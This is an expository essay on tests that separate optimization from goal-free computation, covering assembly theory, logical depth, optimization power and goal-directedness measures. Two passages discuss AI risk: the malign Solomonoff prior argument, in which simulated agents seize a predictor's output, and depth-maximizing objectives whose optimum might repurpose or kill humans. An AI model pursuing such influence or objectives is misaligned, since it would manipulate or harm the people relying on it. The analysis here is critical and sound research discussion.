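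A molecule's assembly index is the smallest number of joining operations that can build it from single chemical bonds, when any part already built can be reused. For example, building the string ABABABAB from single letters takes three joins: A with B, AB with AB, and ABAB with ABAB. A string of eight different letters takes seven, because no part repeats.

The number of copies matters because a random process might make one complicated molecule but is unlikely to make the same one thousands of times. To estimate how unlikely, Marshall and colleagues simulated random assembly as a walk along a branching tree, where each branch is a possible join. They generated three million trees and recorded the most probable path of each length. For an index between 15 and 20, the probability fell to about one in 10^23, or roughly one molecule in a mole of material, which no known instrument could detect.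 *Measuring Molecular Complexity* states the general conjecture that each additional step makes a nonliving origin exponentially less likely.

A chance of one in 10^23 corresponds to about 76 bits of evidence against random assembly, in the terms used for depth. Like significance, this figure doesn't identify which nonrandom process was at work. Marshall and colleagues say that molecules with a high index require additional constraints on the process that makes them. Life can supply such constraints, but the simulation can't rule out other sources.

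Their evidence on that point comes from real samples. They broke up more than 100 known molecules in a mass spectrometer, which sorts fragments by mass, and found a correlation of 0.89 between the number of peaks in the spectrum and the assembly index. This correlation let them estimate the index for molecules of unknown structure. The samples included bacteria, yeast, beer, whisky, coal, granite, limestone and laboratory mixtures that imitate the chemistry of the early Earth. The analysts did not know the origin of some samples, such as a piece of the Murchison meteorite.

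Only samples from living things scored above about 15. Some whiskies and a bay sediment scored lower even though organisms had made or altered them, so a low score doesn't rule out life, just as shallow behavior doesn't rule out an optimizer.

The samples are for estimating how often nonliving sources give false alarms, and nobody has made this estimate for depth. But finding no false alarms in a small collection doesn't show that they are rare. If one in ten nonliving sources scored above the threshold, a random sample of thirty would still contain no false alarms about 4% of the time. The collection must also include the kinds of sources most likely to give false alarms.

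Heteropolyanions are charged clusters of atoms that form in water before some minerals crystallize, and no organism is needed to make them. *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* reports that their assembly indices range from 2 for the simplest groups to 21 for units in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite. An index of 15 or more is therefore not an unambiguous sign of life, but it could still be good evidence if such clusters are rare where the search takes place.

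### What the assembly index measures

Other critics doubt that construction steps have any special connection with selection. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) argues that the index works like a common family of file compressors, which replace a repeated stretch of data with a reference to an earlier copy. On this view, the index is a rough upper bound on the length of an object's description. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) reports that ordinary compressors and simple statistics match or outperform the index on the tasks its inventors proposed it for. The paper also challenges the assumption that evolution works only by joining parts.

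If a compressor can separate the samples as well as the index can, the evidence for life comes from the comparison with samples of known origin, and any measure that separated them would work. The theoretical inference from construction to selection then adds little to that evidence.

The criticism also shows how the index differs from logical depth. A long random string has a high assembly index because it has few parts to reuse, but it is shallow. Assembly theory relies on the number of copies to exclude such cases. In his talk, Bennett imagines a solution of random, biologically meaningless DNA molecules that enzymes have copied many times. These molecules pass both of the theory's tests because they are long, irregular and abundant, yet nothing selected their sequences, which are as shallow as a series of coin tosses. Someone using assembly theory could still correctly infer life from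 the molecules, because the enzymes came from organisms, but not that selection explains the sequences.

Supporters of the theory have kept the threshold. Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, repeat that nonliving samples stay below about 15 and call biology the most plausible source of the selective pressures that produce higher values. They also express the amount of selection behind a mixture as a sum over every kind of molecule present in more than one copy:

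A = the sum of e^a × n/N

Here a is a molecule's assembly index, n is its number of copies, and N is the total number of molecules. Each additional joining step multiplies a molecule's contribution by about 2.7. Calling the result an amount of selection assumes that only selection could have produced such a mixture, which the critics dispute.

Most of their new work concerns measurement. They trained a program to estimate the index from the simpler spectra that some planned space missions will record. Its error is about a third of the best simple formula's. The program tends to underestimate the index for molecules where it is high, which makes a false alarm less likely.

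Rutter and colleagues also compare the index with two older scores of molecular complexity, the Bertz and Böttcher scores. They divided a database of natural products at an assembly index between 15 and 20 and found that neither older score reproduced the division without a false-positive rate of 17% to 32%. This mismatch shows that the scores measure different things, but not which is better at detecting life, because the assembly index defined the correct answers. The comparison also omits the compressors that the critics favor.

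Rutter and colleagues found that molecules in PubChem, a general chemical database, have higher indices on average than natural products with the same number of bonds. They attribute the most extreme cases to pharmaceuticals, which need a chemist to synthesize them. The finding fits a test for optimizers better than a test for life, because chemists count as optimizers just as evolution does.

*Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism* argues that molecular complexity can't establish a sample's origin unless the chemical setting is also known. Nonliving chemistry can produce complex mixtures, and laboratory handling can alter them. A simpler pattern that fits the surrounding minerals may be more informative than a complex molecule that could be contamination. Similarly, a robot's logically deep record is stronger evidence of a search if the observer knows that no nearby computer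 was running long simulations.

### The share of optimizers among all programs

Without samples, one could try to derive the rates from the random programs that define algorithmic probability. In his 2018 talk, Bennett notes that a positive share of these programs produces self-organizing behavior, under any computable definition of the term. The share is positive because a k-bit program for a self-organizing system has probability 2^−k.

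Bennett calls this "too easy an answer" to the question of self-organization. For k = 1,000, the guaranteed share is only about one in 10^301. The same reasoning gives a positive share to long chains of hashes and to everything else a program can do. Self-organization also doesn't require an optimizer, since Bennett's reversible automaton builds up structure without selecting anything. To support the inference, one would have to know the share of optimizers among the slow programs that print this record.

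He then considers whether to build physical principles such as reversibility, local interactions and noise tolerance into the distribution. This choice could considerably change the odds of an optimizer. A bare chain of hashes does not tolerate noise, because one wrong bit changes every later output. Natural selection can continue despite copying errors and needs some of them to supply new variants. Restricting the distribution to noise-tolerant processes might therefore favor selection, although the distribution would still include goal-free computations with error correction.

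### Agents inside a simulation

The division between S and N assumes that each slow program either selects among alternatives or doesn't. An argument by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this assumption hard to defend. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument in detail. The Solomonoff prior uses algorithmic probability to make predictions. For example, to predict the bit after 0101, it compares the probabilities of 01010 and 01011. A program's running time doesn't affect its weight, so a short program can have a large influence even if it simulates an entire universe.

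Some of these simulated universes may contain agents, which Xu takes to be systems with preferences. His reasoning has four steps:

1. The laws of a simple universe take few bits to specify, and evolution is likely to produce agents in many such universes.
2. The agents tend to gain control of more of their universe the longer it runs.
3. The program has to print something, so it reads its output from some part of the simulation, such as one cell at regular intervals.
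4. Agents who understood this could try to control the likeliest places, and so influence anyone who uses the prior to make decisions.

Xu estimates the size of such a program using the Game of Life, which programmers have written in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8 by 8 square and about 2 for the rule that reads the output, for a total of roughly 16 bytes. His full range is 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

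The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu points out that a pattern of 10 cells can grow forever, and that one of 12 cells can copy itself in a variant of the game. Neither is close to an intelligent agent, and nobody knows whether any of the 2^64 patterns in an 8 by 8 square would lead to one.

Even so, the argument shows why one can't sort programs by reading their code. Suppose a program runs the Game of Life from a fixed pattern and prints the state of one cell every million steps. The code contains no criterion, so it looks like a simulation without a goal. But if agents come to control that cell, their choices determine the output. A program that reads a cell in an empty region might differ by only a few bits but belong in the other group. To classify the two programs, one would have to follow each run in full and find out what determined the printed states.

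If agents do gain control over time, this partly supports the claim that most long computations are optimizations. Among programs that simulate a universe hospitable to life, the slowest would usually have outputs that agents had shaped. But the argument doesn't apply to slow programs that don't simulate a world, such as a chain of hashes.

Critics have mainly questioned whether the agents could influence the output deliberately. In the discussion *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, one critic objects that agents inside a simulation can't observe how the program chooses what to print. With 80 unknown instructions and three possibilities for each, they would have to guess among 3^80 rules. Christiano replies there that the agents can ignore rules they can't influence and send the same message through many channels at once. For instance, they might build vast numbers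 of cameras or arrange matter into star-sized clumps.

The inference from depth needs much less than this. The agents don't have to know that anyone is reading the output, as long as their choices affect it. People walking past a street camera shape its footage without intending to. A program that reproduced the footage by simulating the whole city would contain many optimizers, even though some details, such as the movement of clouds, would not depend on them.

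A reviewer of Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* raises another objection on LessWrong. Given enough data, the Solomonoff prior predicts any computable world as well as the best program does. Agents who distorted its predictions would make errors and lose their influence, so their presence among the programs is not enough to give them control. The reviewer allows an exception where the predictions affect the world being predicted. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth takes Christiano's argument more seriously than he once did but still has many reservations.

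The reviewer's guarantee concerns the accuracy of future predictions, but the observer of a robot has a finished record. Every program that prints this record exactly is equally accurate on it, whether or not the program contains agents. The guarantee therefore does not establish how much of the record's probability comes from programs with agents, and no one has a method for estimating that.

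## Tests that separate search from simulation

A search and a goal-free simulation can run equally long and leave equally deep records. To tell them apart, an observer needs a further test based on the criterion a search uses to select. Three cases from earlier sections can help evaluate possible tests. The 17×17 grid coloring came from a search, though it has little or no depth. The center column of Rule 30 may be deep but has no goal. Perfect play in a chess endgame may also be deep, and it is optimal by definition. A good test would identify the coloring and the chess play as products of search, but not the column.

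### A criterion that is quick to check

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A record could therefore pass a test for search if it meets a criterion that is short to state, quick to check, and hard to meet by luck.

The coloring passes. Four random corners share a color with probability 1/64, so a random coloring contains 18,496/64 = 289 forbidden rectangles on average. If the rectangles were independent, the share of colorings with none would be (63/64)^18,496, or about one in 2^420, but they overlap, so this is only a rough estimate. The observer also has to allow for the many criteria she could have tried. At most 2^L criteria take L bits to program, so the chance that a random coloring meets any L-bit criterion this selective is at most 2^(L − 420). If the checking program takes 300 bits, this chance is less than one in 10^36.

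Nobody knows a criterion for the Rule 30 column that is both quick to check and selective. "About half the cells are 1" is quick to check but rules out very little. Wolfram counted 25,038 more 1s in the first billion cells than an even split would give, and nearly nine in ten strings of a billion coin tosses come at least that close to even. The only known selective criterion is "equals the Rule 30 column", and checking it means running the automaton.

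The check has to be much faster than the original computation. Otherwise, any process without a goal would pass if we had a complete log of its steps. For example, someone with a printout of every row of Rule 30 can confirm that each cell follows from the three above it, and only one printout passes. But checking the printout takes as many steps as producing it did.

A million zeros also pass, because "every bit is 0" is short, quick to check and very selective. Requiring depth as well excludes them. A list of the prime factors of 2^n + 1 for every n up to 1,000 might be both slow to produce and quick to check. Anyone can multiply the factors together and test that each is prime, but no fast way to find them all is publicly known.

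Even if an answer takes far more work to compute than to check, that doesn't prove a search produced it. Suppose we want a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. For primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 23, a formula gives the answer. We raise 13 to the power (23 + 1)/4 = 6 and take the remainder after dividing by 23, which is also 6. To check it, we square 6 to get 36, then subtract 23 to get 13. With a 2,000-bit prime of this kind, the formula takes about 2,000 squarings and the check takes one, but the formula never compares candidates. The formula for the 20×16 grid coloring is a similar case. So the test finds results that fit a criterion, whether or not a search produced them.

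Perfect chess play fails the test because, as far as anyone knows, confirming it requires an endgame table or the work of computing one. An observer can quickly check that a game ended in checkmate, but White may have won only because Black blundered. To confirm that White played perfectly, the observer has to know that no other move would have been better against any defense.

A complete table that lists the number of moves to checkmate is easier to check. In one pass, a program can confirm that every won position has a move to a position that is lost one move sooner, and that every move from a lost position leads to a won one. But an efficient backward analysis can build the table in about the same time, so the output of optimization can fail the quick-check test.

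### Optimization power

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky measures optimization by how small a target a process hits. As Yudkowsky (2008) explains in *Measuring Optimization Power*, one ranks all possible outcomes by preference and counts those at least as good as the actual one:

optimization power = log₂ (all possible outcomes / outcomes ranked at least as high)

Twenty numbered cards have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, and only one is fully sorted, so sorting them takes about 61 bits of optimization power. If we rank colorings by how few forbidden rectangles they contain, the 17×17 coloring scores about 420 bits by the estimate above. When outcomes are not equally likely to begin with, we add up their probabilities instead of counting them.

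Chess scores high on this measure. Suppose exactly one of White's thirty legal moves is best at each of the 545 turns. A player moving at random would find them all with probability 30^−545, which gives about 2,700 bits. The observer still needs the endgame table to know which moves were best.

Applying the measure to Rule 30 requires a preference ordering over strings. If strings with more 1s are better, about 6% of random billion-bit strings do at least as well as the first billion cells of Rule 30's center column, so those cells score about 4 bits. If the ordering instead ranks that exact string above all others, the same cells score a billion bits.

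Logical depth doesn't help to choose between preference orderings. It depends on the record, the reference computer and the significance level, and would be the same if everyone's preferences were reversed. For instance, a chess policy that always makes the best move and one that always makes the worst move choose moves at opposite ends of the ranking in most positions. Yet the two policies take about the same amount of work to compute, since both depend on the same tables.

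Yudkowsky raises a version of this problem himself, asking how we know that no mind wanted the exact random-looking string produced by thirty coin flips. He answers that a claim about a goal is justified only if stating what the mind wants, and how good it is at getting it, shortens the whole description of what we observe. The claim must also do better than explanations without a goal. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to do so is pointless. By this rule, a wish to produce the Rule 30 column explains nothing that the rule's eight-entry table doesn't already explain.

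The formula doesn't include running time. The sorted cards score 61 bits whether someone shuffled them for a billion years or laid them out by counting to twenty. A commenter on the essay compares a process that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak among many. The two processes get the same score if their landscapes are the same size, though the second task seems harder. The reply is that the measure describes the target, not the effort of a particular search. Logical depth does depend on running time, so it might distinguish the two results if every method of finding the highest peak were slow, but it doesn't measure whether a result is a high point or a low one.

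Another commenter objects to treating a high score as direct evidence of an optimizer. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome that scores 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 tries. As with the rates of deep behavior, the evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is with an optimizer compared with how probable it is without one.

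### Goals as short descriptions

Another approach is to look for behavior with a short description. Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, proves that the best option by a simple criterion is itself simple. A program can list all the options, order them from best to worst, and pick one by its rank r. For a problem of a given size, therefore,

K(option) ≤ K(set of options) + K(criterion) + K(r) + a constant

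The best option has r = 1, which adds almost nothing to the bound. An option with r around a trillion adds about 40 bits. The bound is less useful when the criterion is long. To match n people to n jobs, for example, the criterion has to include a table of how well each person suits each job, which typically takes on the order of n² bits.

The result doesn't work in reverse, so a goal can't be inferred from simplicity. Dingle notes that the worst option is also simple, since its rank can be described briefly as "last", and that other simple options may fall anywhere in between. The argument ignores running time and allows the ordering to take exponentially long, so an optimum may be deep or shallow.

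There are few simple objects, so Dingle also expects unrelated criteria to share an optimum more often than they would by chance. A sphere has the smallest surface area for its volume, and mathematicians suspect that it is also the convex shape that packs least densely. A spherical object's shape therefore doesn't show which of these criteria it was designed to meet, if either.

A process with no criterion may even be good at finding optima. In *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue that extreme options are more likely to be simple under certain circumstances, and that sampling candidates by algorithmic probability may be an effective way to optimize. If so, Bennett's monkey would find optima more often than uniform sampling over all strings would, even though it has no preference among results.

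Michele Campolo, who works on AI alignment, uses description length to distinguish agents with goals from agents without them. A policy that assigns a randomly chosen action, out of four, to each of a million situations takes about two million bits to describe. A policy with a simple goal, such as that of the maze-solving networks Hubinger and colleagues discuss, can have a far shorter description.

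One objection is that "always do A" is an even shorter description. Campolo agrees that such an agent has no real goal, because it does nothing to ensure it can still do A if something goes wrong. A commenter suggests that a goal may also have to concern the world and not just the agent's own output. Campolo doesn't think every goal must, but agrees that the distinction is useful here. Both requirements go beyond description length, and without them the Rule 30 column passes the test as easily as perfect chess does.

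This test also doesn't measure running time. A trained network's Kolmogorov complexity, like AlphaZero's, is at most about the length of the code that trains it, however long the training takes.

*Draft: Detecting optimization* (Altair, 2023) derives a similar test from Bayes' rule. A fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row about once in a million tries. Even if only one coin in a thousand always lands heads, twenty heads make the odds about 1,000 to 1 that this is such a coin. An irregular sequence isn't similar evidence against a fair coin, because a coin made to produce exactly that sequence would be extremely improbable beforehand. Altair proposes treating a system's final state the same way, with shorter programs as the more probable explanations. A state with a short description then probably came from some mechanism rather than chance.

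He also argues that we should expect short descriptions from optimizers in particular. If an optimizer stores its criterion inside itself, the criterion must be much smaller than the state of the whole system, because the optimizer is only part of that system.

But the mechanism need not be an optimizer. Altair's example of a hidden pattern is a series of coin flips that matches the binary digits of pi. The match would be overwhelming evidence against a fair coin, yet a program can compute pi without ranking one digit above another. A commenter asks whether Altair simply means nonrandomness by optimization. The test does seem to detect any pattern, and it does not measure running time. Altair also suggests checking whether the process achieves the same thing in other environments, and whether it contains an explicit criterion, sensors and actuators. These checks bear more directly on whether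 the process is an optimizer, but they require access to the system as well as to its record.

### The telos margin and the cost of search

The LessWrong essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* compares two descriptions of the same agent. One states how the agent acts on everything it has observed so far. The other states a utility function, a rule that scores possible histories, for which those actions are the best available. The telos margin is the amount by which the second description is shorter:

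telos margin = complexity of behavior − complexity of utility

The complexity of the utility function includes the bits needed to pick out the agent's behavior from all the behaviors that are optimal under that function. Otherwise, a function that scores every history as 0 would explain any behavior, because every behavior is optimal under it. A small constant also accounts for converting one form into the other.

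A pocket calculator has almost no margin, because the goal "give the right answer to each sum" takes about as long to state as the calculator's procedure. The essay's contrasting example is an AI that does whatever produces the most paperclips. Its behavior would be extremely complicated, but a program that recognizes paperclips might be short. Humans fall between the two.

Rule 30 correctly gets no margin, because a goal of producing its column is as long as the rule. Perfect chess play is a problem, though, because a small program can generate the endgame tables, so the behavior's complexity exceeds the goal's by little more than the length of that program. The same would be true of the paperclip AI if a program of moderate length could find its best actions by search. Its behavior might look endlessly inventive and still have a short description. The essay's definition leaves some room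 for a larger margin, because it uses the predictions of the Solomonoff prior to assess behavior, and no program can compute that prior exactly.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, noticed this problem while trying to define when behavior has a goal. Any behavior is optimal for a contrived goal that rewards exactly that behavior, so she wanted to exclude goals as complicated as the behavior they explain. But a policy can be described as "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs", which is only slightly longer than a description of the goal and beliefs, so description length alone can't show that a policy is much more complicated than its goal.

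Her first solution counts computation. The cost C of a policy is a weighted sum of the length of the program that generates it and measures of the time and memory needed, both to prepare the policy and to run it. Times enter as logarithms, so trying 2^40 options costs about as much as storing a 40-bit answer. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a goal, with suitable beliefs about the environment, such that every policy that does at least as well satisfies

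C(policy) ≥ C(goal) + cost of the beliefs + g

The penalty on the beliefs measures how far they are from a standard prior that favors simple environments. A goal that rewards only one exact behavior has about the same penalty as the behavior itself, so g is near zero. The Rule 30 column's g is no higher. A positive g requires a goal that is easy to evaluate but hard to achieve, much like a coloring that is quick to check but slow to find. Unlike the quick-check test, Kosoy's definition can accept perfect chess play, because the goal only has to score finished games, not certify each move.

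The scores may be small. The seven-piece tables cover about 500 trillion positions, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about 49. If the logarithm of computing time has a weight of one in the score, the time needed to fill the tables adds only about 49 units, even if no shortcut exists. Changing the reference computer could shift program lengths by more than that. Kosoy acknowledges that description length has an arbitrary constant, and that a sharp concept needs cases where complexity grows without limit.

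She later found a version that leaves out running time and uses the Solomonoff prior instead. In that version, a perfectly goal-directed policy is one that no program can compute, so perfect chess play doesn't qualify. In the version with running times, fixing the goal and beliefs makes g very close to Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and computationally demanding policies as the improbable ones.

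Even a high g might not reveal the goal. Another participant in the discussion points out that two different goals can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replies that she aims to produce behavior that serves the unknown goal, which doesn't always require identifying it.

### Recovery after a disturbance

Someone who can interfere with a process can also test it by disturbing it. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states toward a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so after a disturbance.

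His first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by starting with a guess x and repeatedly replacing it with x − 0.004x(x² − 2). From 1, the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses then rise slowly toward 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 during the run, the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses then fall back toward 1.414. The program recovers from any positive guess below about 15, but a small negative guess leads it to −1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a value during the run.

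Rule 30 fails this test. Its formula is left XOR (center OR right), so flipping a cell always flips the next value of the cell to its right, as long as nothing further to the right has changed. The right edge of the disturbance therefore moves one cell to the right at every step, so a flip to the left of the center column eventually changes that column.

A perfect chess player passes the recovery test because it still wins after someone moves a piece to another square, provided the position is still a win. A recording of the same game would fail, because its next move may be useless or illegal. Without that change, the player and the recording can produce identical moves with identical depth, so recovery can distinguish them when depth can't. Recovery doesn't distinguish a search from a stored table, since the table also has a reply for each new position.

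If someone repaints a cell in the finished coloring, the mistake stays. The program that searched for the coloring might have repaired the mistake while running, so the test is useless for a fossil or any other record whose source has stopped.

Some simple physical systems also pass the test easily. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, and Flint counts it as a weak optimizing system. A robot that guards the ball is a stronger one because it can also lift the ball over a barrier. Colliding billiard balls fail because a small push changes where they come to rest, and a satellite fails because it stays in its new orbit after a push. The universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, since almost all its possible states are already close to the disordered ones it moves toward.

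A commenter adds the example of a metal bar that returns to an even temperature after being heated at one end. Under the working definition, the ball and the bar are not optimizers, and their final states are shallow. *Defining optimization*, a reference page on the theory of agents, instead accepts that any system with an attractor (a set of states that nearby states move toward) is an optimizer, and describes the more interesting optimizers as agents. It also says that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted.

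A reviewer on LessWrong argues that Flint's definition just describes an attractor, and that the clause about disturbances adds nothing, because a disturbed system will still move to the target if it remains in the basin of attraction. The reviewer says the definition leaves out learning, because an agent can steer many different environments toward a goal without knowing in advance which one it is in, while a ball can only roll downhill.

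The choice of description affects the result here too. One commenter points out that you can add any number of variables that reset to zero at every step. The range of starting states can then be as wide as you like while the set of target states stays the same size, so almost any system looks like a powerful optimizer. Another commenter mentions a program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation once. Many people would still call it an optimizer, though it has no series of guesses to disturb.

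Flint's definition doesn't include running time, so a test could require both recovery and depth. This would exclude the ball, whose resting place is shallow, and Rule 30, which doesn't recover. But Gács's noise-tolerant automaton could run a long chain of hashes, return to the correct chain after a disturbance, and produce a record that may be deep, all without selecting for any particular hash. The quick-check test would reject that record if nobody could verify it without recomputing the chain, but it would also reject perfect chess play.

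### Maximizing depth relative to human history

Some writers have proposed depth as a goal. Delahaye and Vidal, in *Universal ethics*, treat organized complexity as intrinsically valuable, measure it by logical depth, and conclude that we should preserve and increase it. A LessWrong post, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, proposes a depth-based formula for an imaginary machine that is arbitrarily good at maximizing any formula. The formula is meant to keep humanity in existence without anyone having to define human values.

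Let h be a complete description of humanity today and u a description of the universe at some future time. D(u) is the depth of that future, and D(u/h) is its depth relative to h. The first version of the proposal maximizes

D(u/h) / D(u)

A commenter asked why such a future should contain people who think. The machine could keep human brains and use their neurons to encode how long various Turing machines run before they halt. The proposal's author answered that this future would have a very large D(u), which would lower its score, but D(u/h) would grow too. Suppose h is 10^30 steps deep and the halting times take 10^60 further steps to compute. Both depths would then be about 10^60, and their ratio would be almost exactly 1, the highest score possible.

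After this exchange, the author changed the formula to

D(u) − D(u/h)

which rewards only the depth that a future owes to human history. This score has a ceiling. One way to compute u is to compute h first and then compute u from h, so D(u) is at most roughly D(h) + D(u/h), and the difference is at most roughly D(h). A disk that holds an exact copy of h already reaches that ceiling, because its depth is about D(h) and its depth relative to h is close to zero. Another commenter had described such an outcome when discussing the first version, with a machine that scans everyone's brain, stores the scans securely and kills everyone.

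If the future with the halting times also keeps a copy of h, its score under the new formula is (10^30 + 10^60) − 10^60 = 10^30 steps, the same as the disk's. A future in which people live well and remember their history would also score about 10^30. Depth measures how much computation went into these futures, but not what it was about. The author hoped that a complete enough h would contain human values, but the formula doesn't distinguish those values from the rest of h.
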